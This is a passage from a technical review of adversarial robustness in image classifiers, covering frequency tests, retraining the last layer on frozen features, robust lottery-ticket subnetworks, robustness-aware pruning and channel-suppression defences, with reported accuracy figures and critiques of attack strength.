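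A network can also have the frequency profile of a robust one without being very robust. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The perturbations PGD found for this classifier had little high-frequency content, much like those for an adversarially trained network. The classifier withstood small perturbations better than a standard network did, but it was far less robust to larger ones than the adversarially trained network.

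The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed frequency reliance directly. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) began with networks trained to match human brain activity as well as to classify ImageNet pictures. Across these networks and their controls, robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the share of the perturbation's power between 28 and 56 cycles per image, and 0.87 with the share below 3.5 cycles per image.

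Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to rely on these bands. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they scrambled the phases of all waves outside the chosen band, which destroyed the patterns there but kept the amplitudes. The networks came to rely more on the chosen band. However, relying on the 28–56 band made them less robust, despite the 0.98 correlation, and a stronger bias reduced their robustness further. Relying on low frequencies brought only modest gains, even though it shifted the networks' frequency profiles much further than the brain data had. Shao and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a network which frequencies to use without teaching it what information to extract from them.

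An experiment by Yin and colleagues also suggests that a network's robustness to a perturbation depends on more than the perturbation's amplitude at each frequency. They trained a network on random noise with the same average amplitude at each frequency as fog. Its heat map improved at low frequencies, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Maiya and colleagues interpret this as a claim that training on low-frequency perturbations doesn't protect against them, and report the opposite for adversarial training. But the two results are compatible, because the network failed on fog, whose waves combine into a structured haze that random noise lacks.

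Frequency tests can still help describe individual features. A researcher could run the frequency-restricted attack of Maiya and colleagues on one feature instead of the class score to find a critical radius for each feature in each frequency band. This would distinguish features that are fragile only at high frequencies from those that are fragile across the spectrum. The studies here apply frequency tests to whole networks or layers, so they don't measure how these radii are distributed across a network's features.

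## Retraining only the last layer on frozen features

Retraining only a network's final layer tests more directly whether standard and adversarially trained networks differ in their features or in how they weight them. If a standard network already has enough robust features, new weights in that layer should be able to make it robust.

### The design and what its results imply

The researcher removes the final layer of a trained network and freezes the rest, so that the vector of penultimate features φ(x) never changes. A new linear layer, called a linear head or linear probe, then learns to classify from those features. Training on clean pictures chooses the weights W that minimise the average of L(Wφ(x), y). Adversarial training of the head minimises the average of

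max over allowed δ of L(Wφ(x + δ), y).

The attack still changes pixels, so its gradients pass through the frozen layers. The meaning of the result depends on which features the researcher froze and how the head was trained:

| Frozen features | Head trained on | If the new network is robust | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean pictures | Even ordinary weights make these features robust | Little follows, because nothing discouraged the head from using fragile features |
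| Standard | Adversarial pictures | Reweighting is enough | The features probably have to change |
| Adversarially trained | Clean pictures | The features are robust without a special weighting | The layer still contains useful but fragile combinations |

Adversarially training only the head avoids the poor local minima that can occur in ordinary adversarial training. For a fixed perturbation, the usual loss is convex in the head's weights W, and the maximum of convex functions is also convex, so the worst-case loss is convex in W. Training can still stop too early or use too weak an attack.

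When two classes are equally common, a head that ignores the features gives each class a probability of one half, so its loss is log 2, or about 0.69, under any attack. Giving a small weight w to a feature with robust usefulness γ changes the loss under attack to about log 2 − wγ/2. So if any direction in the layer has a positive γ, some head can achieve a loss below log 2 under attack.

The converse also holds. Let m be the label times the head's score. The loss log(1 + e^(−m)) is at least log 2 − m/2, so if the average loss under attack is below log 2, the average m under attack must be positive. The head's score is then a direction with positive robust usefulness. Training one head well can therefore test whether a robust direction exists, without attacking every direction separately. It can't test whether any individual neuron is robust, since a robust sum may consist entirely of fragile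 neurons.

### Clean heads on adversarially trained features

In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) divided the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues into 17 blocks. They reset the last few blocks to random weights, trained only those blocks on clean images for 20,000 steps, and repeated this with progressively more blocks. Retraining only the final layers did not lower the network's accuracy of about 46% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, and retraining just the last block of normalisation and the linear layer raised it slightly. Robustness dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks. A CIFAR-100 network behaved similarly, and Shafahi and colleagues concluded that robustness comes mainly from the deep features.

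Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, pointed out that this test of retraining on the original dataset needed repeating on more models. They retrained the linear layers of many adversarially trained networks on clean pictures for 15 epochs, and got a different result. These are their figures for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, before and after retraining. Each network faced 20-step PGD at the same ℓ2 budget it was trained with:

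| ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.34% → 88.78% | 68.30% → 67.16% |
| 1 | 80.14% → 82.53% | 51.44% → 46.77% |
| 2 | 64.43% → 72.23% | 33.38% → 20.36% |
| 3 | 59.25% → 67.69% | 22.85% → 8.71% |
| 4 | 46.54% → 56.48% | 16.26% → 4.87% |

The perturbation budget accounts for much of the disagreement. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is common for CIFAR-10, retraining lowered robust accuracy by only about one percentage point, close to what Shafahi and colleagues found. The large losses came at budgets where adversarial training had already lowered clean accuracy a lot, so a head trained on clean images could gain more accuracy by using fragile features.

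But the budget can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained at a budget of 1 was about as accurate under attack as the one Shafahi and colleagues used, and it still lost 4.67 points. Shafahi and colleagues also used a much wider network, but width seems to matter little. On ImageNet at a budget of 3, ResNet-18 lost 3.88 points, ResNet-50 lost 4.41, and a double-width ResNet-50 lost 4.01.

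The two studies also used different norms. This alone is unlikely to explain the result, because clean heads can lose robustness under an ℓ∞ attack too. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, trained a clean head and an adversarial head for CIFAR-10 on the same frozen vision transformer, which had been adversarially trained on ImageNet. The clean head scored 89.57% on clean images and 19.87% under 10-step PGD at 8/255, while the adversarial head scored 84.42% and 35.81%. The head's weights therefore affect robustness even when the features come from adversarial training.

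The remaining possible explanation is how far each group trained the head. Gradient descent tends to fit the directions with the most variation first, and Shafahi and colleagues used a small learning rate of 0.001, so their head may have given little weight to the weaker directions, which are probably the fragile ones. In their 2026 work on diffusion models, Huang and colleagues projected the features of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network onto its K strongest directions before the final layer. As K grew, clean accuracy kept recovering, but robust accuracy rose and then fell. The weaker directions therefore improved accuracy on clean images and reduced it under attack, much as in Robust Feature Inference. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by varying how long the head is trained.

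Carletti and colleagues infer that the features offer different degrees of robustness depending on which combinations the classifier selects, and suggest that one could sort them by robustness. They did not score single features, so their results do not show whether such a list would have a gap. They also say their result challenges the belief that the features of adversarially trained networks are inherently robust. This is partly fair, but the features still differ greatly from standard ones. When Shafahi and colleagues trained heads on clean CIFAR-10 images using frozen CIFAR-100 networks, accuracy under PGD was 17.70% with adversarially trained features and 0.00% with standard ones.

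### Retraining at different depths

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, extended the method to every depth. They divided VGG and ResNet networks into six modules, chose a cut-off, and retrained all the modules either before or after it from random weights. They retrained standard networks adversarially and adversarially trained networks on clean data, then tested them with 200-step PGD.

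On CIFAR-10, adversarially retraining the early modules of a standard network made it robust, but retraining only the late modules did not. Retraining just the first two modules of an adversarially trained network on clean data removed its robustness and hardly changed its clean accuracy. In a layer-by-layer version with ResNet-18, the gains levelled off after the first seven layers. On ImageNet the middle modules mattered too, although that experiment covered only ResNet-50 and used a one-step attack in training.

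Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that vulnerability is associated with the early layers, and that retraining those layers is both necessary and sufficient for robustness. However, their comparison favors the early layers, which can adapt to the frozen layers after them when retrained. Late layers receive only what the early layers pass on, so they may be unable to undo damage done earlier. The experiment shows that robust early layers are needed, but late layers could still amplify a perturbation that reaches them.

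The result is also consistent with standard networks having fragile penultimate features. Retraining an early layer changes the inputs to every later layer, so the later features change even if their weights stay the same. The result therefore doesn't support freezing a standard network's penultimate features and retraining only the last layer.

Siddiqui and Breuel also plotted the activations of clean and attacked pictures in two dimensions. In a standard ResNet-50, the two sets differed after an early module and hardly overlapped after a late one. Adversarial training brought them much closer together. Such plots can exaggerate separation, but if attacks produce activations that clean pictures never do, a head trained on clean pictures cannot learn which directions are dangerous.

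### Adversarial heads on standard features

Hua and colleagues ran the more informative test, with adversarial training of the head. They froze transformers that had learned from ImageNet, with or without adversarial training, and a transformer from CLIP, which learned from a much larger dataset. The new tasks were CIFAR-10 and Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 257 classes. They trained each head with 7-step PGD at 8/255 and tested it with 10-step PGD at the same budget. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under attack:

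| Frozen network | CIFAR-10 | Caltech256 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, standard | 52.99% / 0.21% | 53.80% / 0.50% |
| ViT, CLIP | 74.88% / 0.00% | 26.06% / 0.54% |
| Swin, standard | 42.13% / 1.62% | 25.92% / 0.60% |
| ViT, adversarially trained | 84.42% / 35.81% | 79.35% / 48.22% |
| Swin, adversarially trained | 84.16% / 37.30% | 81.79% / 54.47% |

None of the standard networks produced a robust classifier. Ten-step PGD is a fairly weak attack, but a stronger one could only lower these scores. The change of dataset can't explain the failure either, since the adversarially trained networks were transferred in the same way.

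Changing the features worked much better than reweighting them. When Hua and colleagues adversarially retrained all of the standard ViT's weights for CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD was 50.45%. Retraining only the bias terms (the constants each unit adds) and the head gave 31.19%. A fairly restricted change to the features can therefore add a good deal of robustness on CIFAR-10, though the same change gave only 16.07% on Caltech256.

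Frozen standard features may keep some weak information under attack, so the near-zero scores do not prove that they contain no robust direction. A head that always answers "cat" gets 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack, which is more than any of the standard networks got. Adversarial training minimises loss rather than errors, so it did not produce that head. For example, a head that gives a perturbed cat picture a 40% probability of being a cat and 60% of being a dog answers wrongly, but its loss is 0.92, compared with 2.30 for a head that gives all ten classes equal probability. Hua and colleagues report accuracies but not the loss under attack, which would help settle whether the features keep such information.

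The adversarial heads on robust features also lose accuracy under stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, the Swin head's accuracy fell from 37.30% under PGD to 26.6% under AutoAttack. On a dataset of dog breeds, it scored 73.5% under AutoAttack at 4/255 but 30.9% at 8/255. Hua and colleagues suggest that accuracy drops at 8/255 because the frozen network's own adversarial training used a budget of 4/255.

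*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports similar results from a broader comparison of adversarially trained heads on 40 frozen networks, including ones from CLIP and DINO, across six small datasets. Only five of the networks were adversarially trained before being frozen, but the three best combinations of network and training loss all used one of these five. Retraining the whole network instead of just the head raised the best total score by 53%. That score combines clean accuracy with performance under ordinary corruptions and AutoAttack in three norms, so it doesn't measure worst-case robustness alone.

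The attack used to train the head seems to matter less than the features. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) finds no significant difference between training the head with FGSM and with PGD. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), an encoder's vulnerability on ImageNet largely carries over to linear heads for new tasks.

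*Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that the image-only encoder DINOv2 is extremely vulnerable to attacks on its features. These attacks push the whole feature vector away from its clean value without using a head. Their success makes a robust head unlikely but doesn't rule one out, because a head could put no weight on the directions that change most.

### An apparent exception from diffusion models

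Frozen diffusion models seem to be an exception when tested with PGD, but not with AutoAttack. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) added noise to each CIFAR-10 picture, passed it through a frozen diffusion model, and trained a small head on the model's internal activations, with no adversarial training at any stage. One linear head scored 81% on clean pictures and 60.64% under 20-step PGD, but only 4% under AutoAttack.

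Nonlinear heads with an attention layer seemed to do better. One scored 56% under AutoAttack but only 44.38% under APGD, one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD, which should not happen with a fixed classifier. The likely cause is the random noise, which changes each time the network runs, so a perturbation that works with one draw may fail with the next.

Huang and colleagues attacked another of these attention heads with gradients averaged over many draws of noise. Its accuracy was 17.3% under this attack, compared with the 46.0% reported under AutoAttack. Their own linear head used fixed noise and withstood only small perturbations. Diffusion features may thus be somewhat more robust than those of a standard classifier, but they have not produced a classifier comparable in robustness to an adversarially trained one.

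Adding layers on top of standard features can also make a network look more robust than it is. Shafahi and colleagues trained up to five hidden layers on frozen standard ImageNet features, using clean CIFAR-100 images. Accuracy under PGD rose from 0.00% with a linear head to 6.61% with five hidden layers. They suspected gradient masking, and accuracy fell back to 0.00% under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

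Unlike these experiments, last-layer retraining against spurious correlations involves no adversary. Suppose a network recognises cows partly by the grass behind them. A researcher can retrain its last layer on a set with as many cows on sand as on grass, so that the background no longer predicts the label. If the retrained layer works on cows in unusual places, the frozen features must contain information about the animal itself. Those features could still be fragile, since this test doesn't search for the small change to each picture that would disrupt them most.

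### Diffused redundancy and the ranking of neurons

A head can also do well with only part of a layer. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, trained linear heads on randomly chosen neurons from the penultimate layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50. With a random 20% of the neurons, or about 410 out of 2,048, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of that for the full layer. Different random choices gave almost the same accuracy. Nanda and colleagues call this diffused redundancy and measure it as

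1 − the smallest share of neurons that reaches a fraction d of the full layer's accuracy,

averaged over random subsets. With d = 0.9, ResNet-50 scored 0.90 on CIFAR-10, which means that a random tenth of the layer was enough. It scored only 0.20 on a dataset with 102 kinds of flower, so redundancy depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the width of the layer. In a ResNet-50 whose penultimate layer had only eight neurons, the head needed almost all of them.

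Random subsets containing more than about 20% of the layer's neurons did about as well as an equal number of the layer's strongest directions. They also did better than an equal number of random weighted combinations of neurons, which gives some support to using neurons as the units to score.

Redundancy makes it risky to infer a neuron's importance from its rank. A neuron can be highly useful on its own and still be unnecessary because many others carry the same information. Small sampling errors can also decide the order of nearly interchangeable neurons. If a researcher keeps only the top-ranked 20% and accuracy hardly falls, that supports the ranking only if a random 20% does clearly worse. In *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, for instance, pruning nearly half of the neurons made almost no difference. A random half might have given much the same result, although Nanda and colleagues trained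 a new head for each subset, which makes it easier to do without the missing neurons.

This control is even more important for adversarially trained networks. Nanda and colleagues found more redundancy in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in a standard one, and Carletti and colleagues found more near-duplicate channels in adversarially trained networks. So a small set of "robust" neurons from such a network could classify well simply because most sets of that size do.

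Nanda and colleagues measured only clean accuracy, and neurons that are interchangeable on clean pictures may not be under attack. Suppose 100 neurons have identical standardised values on clean pictures, each with a usefulness of 0.6 and a gradient of length 1, and all the gradients are perpendicular. Each neuron then has an ℓ2 critical radius of 0.6. The average of all 100 has the same usefulness but a gradient of length only 0.1, so its critical radius is 6. The average of a random 20 is just as accurate on clean pictures, but its critical radius is about 2.7. If all the gradients pointed the same way, every subset would have a critical radius of 0.6. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to attack the heads trained on random subsets.

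## Robust subnetworks inside standard and untrained networks

Adversarially retraining only the last layer of a standard network left its accuracy under attack near zero. Deleting connections throughout the network can make that accuracy much higher, and the same method finds robust classifiers even inside networks whose weights are still random. Deleting connections also creates new features, so these results don't prove that the robust features were already there.

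### Pruning masks and lottery tickets

A pruning mask m assigns 0 or 1 to each weight in a network. Multiplying the weights θ by m, entry by entry, deletes the connections marked 0 and leaves a subnetwork with weights m ⊙ θ. Some defences apply masks to activations instead.

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large, randomly initialised network contains a sparse subnetwork, or winning ticket, that can match the whole network's accuracy when trained alone. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025) describes the original way to find one, which is to prune the network, reset the remaining weights to their initial random values, and train again.

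A strong lottery ticket is a subnetwork that is accurate without any weight training. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) cites a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights that contains a subnetwork as accurate on ImageNet as a trained ResNet-34. Proofs also show that a large enough random network contains subnetworks that approximate any given target network. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the first of these proofs was for fully connected ReLU networks, and extends the result to attention. The target can be an adversarially trained network, so a large enough random network will contain a robust subnetwork. Finding one is therefore not evidence that the random network already computes robust features.

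### How a mask changes features

Deleting a weight in the final layer only removes one feature from a class score, but deleting an earlier weight changes the sum that a neuron computes and so turns the neuron into a different feature. If a neuron adds a robust input to a fragile, useless one, as in Goh's mixture, deleting the connection to the fragile input leaves a robust feature that the network had already computed. But a filter that covers 3 by 3 positions in 512 channels has 4,608 weights and therefore 2^4608 possible masks, most of which produce functions that the original network never computed.

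A robust subnetwork inside a standard network could therefore mean that standard training learned robust features but combined them badly, if the mask only selects existing features. If the mask instead builds new features, the original ones had to change, as the experiments on frozen features suggest.

### Robust Scratch Tickets

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, searched for robust subnetworks in random networks. They give every weight an adjustable score, and the network uses only the highest-scoring fraction of weights in each layer. This selection has no useful gradient, so the backward pass ignores it and updates all the scores as if every weight were in use. The weights themselves never change. The search looks for the mask that minimises

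Σ max over allowed δ of L(m ⊙ θ, x + δ, y),

subject to a limit on how many weights it keeps. This is the loss from adversarial training, except that the mask changes instead of the weights.

Fu and colleagues describe their tickets as robust "without any model training", meaning only that the weights keep their random values. The search for these tickets still uses labels, adversarial examples and gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, it ran for 160 epochs with seven-step PGD, which takes about 56 million attack gradients for 50,000 training images.

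A mask can also store a lot of information. In the initialisation that worked best, all the weights in a layer have the same size and differ only in sign. A mask that keeps a fifth of about 11 million such weights can hold up to 8 million bits. Fu and colleagues are right that robustness does not require adversarial training of the weights, but they haven't shown that it can arise without an adversarial objective. All three of their search methods used adversarial examples, and the two with one-step attacks found less robust tickets than the one with PGD. A search on clean images would be the natural control.

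The tickets were nearly as robust as adversarially trained networks. A whole ResNet-18 scored 81.73% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 50.19% under 20-step PGD at 8/255 after adversarial training. A ticket with 20% of a random ResNet-18's weights scored only 2.43 points lower on clean pictures and 2.08 points lower under attack. On ImageNet, Fu and colleagues compared networks with similar numbers of weights. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD:

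| Network | Weights | Budget of 2/255 | Budget of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 11.17 million | 56.25% / 37.09% | 50.41% / 25.46% |
| Ticket from a random ResNet-50 | 9.41 million | 53.84% / 35.24% | 46.36% / 21.99% |
| Ticket from a random ResNet-101 | 10.62 million | 60.56% / 40.65% | 54.84% / 26.68% |

The ResNet-101 ticket spreads its weights over many more layers than ResNet-18 does, so its lead may come from the architecture.

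For tickets that kept 1–20% of the weights, adversarially fine-tuning those weights changed robust accuracy by −0.22 to +3.52 points. The mask search alone had therefore achieved most of the robust accuracy that the tickets had after fine-tuning.

The search found less robust tickets when the mask had to keep or delete whole rows or kernels of a filter, and none with reasonable robustness when it had to keep or delete whole channels. Deleting whole channels is the closest of these to selecting existing features, so its failure suggests that the successful masks build useful features by changing individual filters.

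### Stronger attacks and failed replications

Fu and colleagues also used Carlini–Wagner attacks, a gradient-free attack and AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, a ticket with 10% of ResNet-18's weights had 45.30% accuracy, compared with 46.39% for the adversarially trained network. Tickets seemed to have an advantage under large ℓ2 perturbations, but the attack used there was probably weak. The whole network was trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, yet it kept 39.04% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2, more than Carletti and colleagues got from a ResNet-18 trained for that budget.

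Later tests gave much lower figures. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, ran AutoAttack on networks from ten methods for pruning individual weights and reported that they could not reproduce the tickets' results on CIFAR-10. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, tried again with a search of only 20 epochs. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for tickets with 10% of the weights:

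| Study | ResNet-18 ticket | VGG-16 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 45.30% | not tested |
| Piras and colleagues, 2024 | 14.31% | 26.99% |
| Piras and colleagues, 2025 | 34.42% | 13.17% |

The adversarially trained ResNet-18 and VGG-16 in the 2025 study scored 49.36% and 45.09%. In the 2024 study, the ResNet-18 ticket's clean accuracy was only 60.92%, so a stronger attack can't fully explain the gap, and the mask search seems to have worked less well. The VGG-16 ticket outperformed the ResNet-18 one in 2024 but was barely better than guessing in 2025, so the method appears sensitive to details of the search.

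On SVHN, however, the 2025 ResNet-18 ticket reached 44.07% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly above the adversarially trained network's 42.08%. The 2025 paper's method, S2AP, searches for masks that stay robust when the scores that determine them change slightly. It changed the ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 by between −1.6 and +0.5 points. Nobody seems to have published an independent test with the full 160 epochs.

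### How perturbations transfer between tickets

Fu and colleagues found that perturbations transferred poorly between tickets of different sizes from the same random network, and between tickets of the same size from different random starts. If the tickets relied on the same fragile features in the same way, a perturbation that fooled one should usually fool the others.

For the ticket with 20% of ResNet-18's weights, PGD perturbations computed for the ticket itself lowered accuracy from about 79% to 48%. Perturbations computed for a ticket of the same size from another random network lowered it only to 68.22%, and those computed for the adversarially trained network lowered it to 66.78%. Perturbations computed for other networks therefore caused between a third and two-fifths of the original drop in accuracy. Two networks can respond to the same pattern but have different worst perturbations,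 so this does not show that the tickets use different features.

Fu and colleagues used the poor transfer of attacks between tickets to build a defence that picks a ticket at random for each prediction. With ResNet-18, its accuracy was 63.93% under PGD and 51.92% under AutoAttack. Two attacks designed for this defence, which combine information from all the tickets, reduced accuracy only to 57.59% and 59.05%. These attacks were weaker than AutoAttack, so their results probably overstate the defence's robustness.

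### Masks over trained weights

Robustness-aware pruning was developed to shrink adversarially trained networks. Pruning usually deletes the smallest weights, but a small weight may still matter for robustness. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) instead learn a score for each weight by minimising the adversarial loss, starting from scores proportional to the trained weights. They use the scores to choose which weights to keep, then adjust those weights with adversarial fine-tuning.

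In a separate experiment, Sehwag and colleagues applied the mask search to a standard VGG-16 without fine-tuning it. The whole network scored 95.0% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% under PGD. A subnetwork with half its weights scored 43.5% under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, compared with 51.9% for an adversarially trained VGG-16.

The experiment also worked in reverse. A mask chosen to improve the adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean pictures raised it from 82.7% to 94.1%. A simpler explanation for both results is that a mask over millions of weights can build features of either kind. If the first result proved that standard networks already contain robust features, the second would suggest that adversarially trained networks still contain the fragile features they had learned to avoid.

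Fu and colleagues ran the same adversarial mask search on random, standard and adversarially trained networks. Adversarially trained weights gave the most robust subnetworks, but random weights gave more robust ones than standard weights did. If the mask only uncovered robust features that standard training had learned, standard weights should have done better than random ones. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the random networks used the best of four initialisations, but the result is hard to reconcile with standard networks containing many hidden robust features.

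Subnetworks are more robust when they are drawn from adversarially trained weights. In their 2025 tests, Piras and colleagues ran 20-epoch searches for both random tickets and HYDRA. With 10% of ResNet-18's weights and no fine-tuning, HYDRA's mask over adversarially trained weights scored 47.41% under AutoAttack, compared with 34.42% for the random ticket. HARP, a similar method that also learns how many weights to keep in each layer, scored 49.42%, about the same as the full network.

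A tenth of the weights can therefore preserve the network's robustness, but this does not mean the other nine-tenths are fragile. Many different subsets might work, just as many random subsets of neurons preserve clean accuracy. In the 2024 benchmark, deleting the smallest 90% of weights left ResNet-18 with 39.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, or 42.19% when the share deleted could vary between layers. HYDRA, which learns which weights matter for robustness, scored 43.34%, only about one percentage point above the better of these simple rules.

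### Adversarial winning tickets

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets*, choose a mask before training and then adversarially train the remaining weights. Their aim is for the sparse network to learn in the same way as the full one. They use a version of the neural tangent kernel that pairs a clean picture x with a perturbed picture x̃′:

Θ(x, x̃′) = ∇_θ f(x) · ∇_θ f(x̃′).

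The search makes the sparse network's initial kernel and its outputs on adversarial examples as close as possible to those of the full network. The kernel measures how a training step on the perturbed image changes the output on the clean one.

On MNIST, a small fully connected network with 1.8% of its weights reached 78.66% accuracy under PGD, compared with 38.23% for an earlier method that repeatedly trains and prunes, and 91.14% for the full network. In a convolutional network, keeping a selected 1% of the weights gave higher accuracy under attack than keeping a random 3%. The choice of which weights to keep therefore affects how robust a sparse network can become through training. But the robustness comes from adversarial training after the weights are selected, so these results are not evidence of robust features in the untrained network.

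### Scoring whole layers

Other researchers measure how much a network's robustness depends on each layer. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, define a layer's robust criticality as

max over allowed Δ of R(θ + Δ) − R(θ),

where R is the loss under attack and Δ changes only that layer's weights, by at most a tenth of their Euclidean length. To save computation, they attack the pictures once, before changing the weights, so the resulting score may be too low.

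In an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the worst change they found to one layer in the second stage lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. For a layer in the fourth stage, the drop was 53.03 points, almost all of the network's robust accuracy. Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned different layers on clean pictures:

| Layers fine-tuned | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
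| None | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| Least critical | 83.44% | 53.65% |
| Most critical | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| Last | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| All | 83.56% | 52.66% |
| Five least critical | 83.70% | 52.35% |

Criticality varied widely across layers, but fine-tuning even the most critical one lowered robust accuracy by only about a point. Criticality measures the worst change to a layer, and ordinary training on clean images may not change the layer nearly as harmfully. The scores also aren't additive across layers. Fine-tuning the five least critical layers together lowered robust accuracy more than fine-tuning the most critical one alone.

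The result for the least critical layer also benefits from how Zhu and colleagues chose the final weights. After fine-tuning, they moved the weights part of the way back towards their original values, stopping where robust accuracy was at most 0.1 points below its original level. The other rows show larger losses, so they apparently did not apply this condition there.

Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, took 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random values. They scored a layer as more critical the more this changed the predicted probabilities on clean images. Adversarial training made the average layer more critical, and the effect grew with the perturbation budget. Most of the increase was in the first two stages, while the fourth stage hardly changed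 or became less critical.

This fits Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that robust early layers are necessary, but seems to conflict with the very high score for a fourth-stage layer in ResNet-18. However, Gavrikov and colleagues compare training methods using clean predictions, while Zhu and colleagues measure loss under attack within a single adversarially trained network. Damaging a late layer would probably ruin clean accuracy too, so a high robust criticality may only mean that the network can't classify anything without that layer.

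## Defences that suppress or rescale fragile channels

Pruning applies the same mask to every image, while several other defences rescale a network's channels separately for each image to try to damp those an attack has disturbed. Each of these defences also tests individual features. If the score it gives each channel correctly identifies harmful ones, damping them should raise robust accuracy under a strong attack, and by more than damping other channels would. Nearly all of these defences add a module to an adversarially trained network, so the relevant comparison is with adversarial training alone.

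### Which channels an attack activates

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) averaged the activations in each of the 512 channels in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They counted a channel as active on a picture if its average exceeded 1% of the largest channel average. In a standard network, PGD attacks raised the activations overall and spread them more evenly across channels. Channels that were rarely active on clean pictures of a class often became active, and the usually active ones were active less often. Adversarial training mostly corrected the size of the activations but only partly their spread. Roughly 150 of the least used channels still responded more to attacked pictures than to clean ones.

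Rare use doesn't show that a channel is non-robust, although Bai and colleagues apply that label to rarely used channels. A channel that is rarely active on aeroplanes may be a good ship detector. If an attack makes the network misclassify some aeroplanes as ships and others as birds, the ship and bird channels both become active, and the channels' average activations over all attacked aeroplanes become more even. This would happen even if every channel were equally robust.

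In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) sorted the same kind of channels by their final-layer weight for the correct class. In a standard network, attacks boosted the channels with negative weights, and in an adversarially trained one, about 150 of these channels were still much more active on attacked pictures. This is partly true by definition, since raising such channels is one of the two ways to lower the class score. Their comparison of classes is more informative. The adversarially trained network classified 69.0% of automobiles correctly under PGD but only 16.7% of cats. For automobiles but not for cats, the most active channels tended to have the largest weights.

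### Channel-wise Activation Suppressing

Bai and colleagues' defence, Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS), adds a small linear classifier to a late layer. From the averaged channels a_k, it computes a score for each class c:

score_c = Σ_k M_kc · a_k.

CAS then uses the weight M_kc as a measure of channel k's importance to class c. During training, it multiplies channel k by M_ky, where y is the true label. At test time the label is unknown, so it multiplies by M_kŷ, where ŷ is the class the added classifier predicts.

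Suppose a slightly perturbed picture of a ship gives two channels the values 1.0 and 1.1. The added classifier's weights are 2 and 0.1 for "ship", and 0.1 and 2 for "aeroplane". The scores are 2.11 and 2.30, so it narrowly predicts "aeroplane". CAS then multiplies the channels by the "aeroplane" weights, which changes their values to 0.1 and 2.2. The later layers therefore receive much stronger evidence for "aeroplane" than the original values gave. CAS amplifies the added classifier's prediction whether it is right or wrong.

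The switch from true to predicted label also brings back the problem of label leakage. In training, the pattern of rescaling reveals the true class, so the later layers can learn to read the class from it. At test time they would then repeat the added classifier's prediction. Bai and colleagues observed that the added classifier's prediction and the network's final prediction become very similar when the module is close to the final layer.

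An attacker should therefore target the added classifier. As long as a perturbation doesn't change that classifier's prediction ŷ, the rescaling stays fixed and the final layer stays confident, so gradients from the final output may help little. Bai and colleagues attacked both outputs through a joint loss. CAS raised accuracy under PGD from 46.50% to 48.88%, and under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 48.97% to 53.33%. With TRADES in place of ordinary adversarial training, it raised Carlini–Wagner accuracy from 50.90% to 67.17%. But single-step FGSM lowered the same network's accuracy further, to 65.21%, and a single-step attack that outperforms an iterative one is a warning sign of gradient masking.

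Yan and colleagues varied how much weight the attack gave to each output of a ResNet-18 with two CAS modules:

| Target of 20-step PGD | Accuracy with CAS |
|---|---|
| No attack | 86.73% |
| Final output only | 88.45% |
| Both outputs, equal weight | 52.86% |
| First CAS module only | 45.29% |

An attack on the final output alone made the network more accurate than it was on clean pictures, so the attack's gradients were clearly misleading. An attack on the first module alone reduced accuracy to below 46.62%, the accuracy of the same network without CAS. With 100 steps, accuracy was 43.22% with CAS and 44.72% without it.

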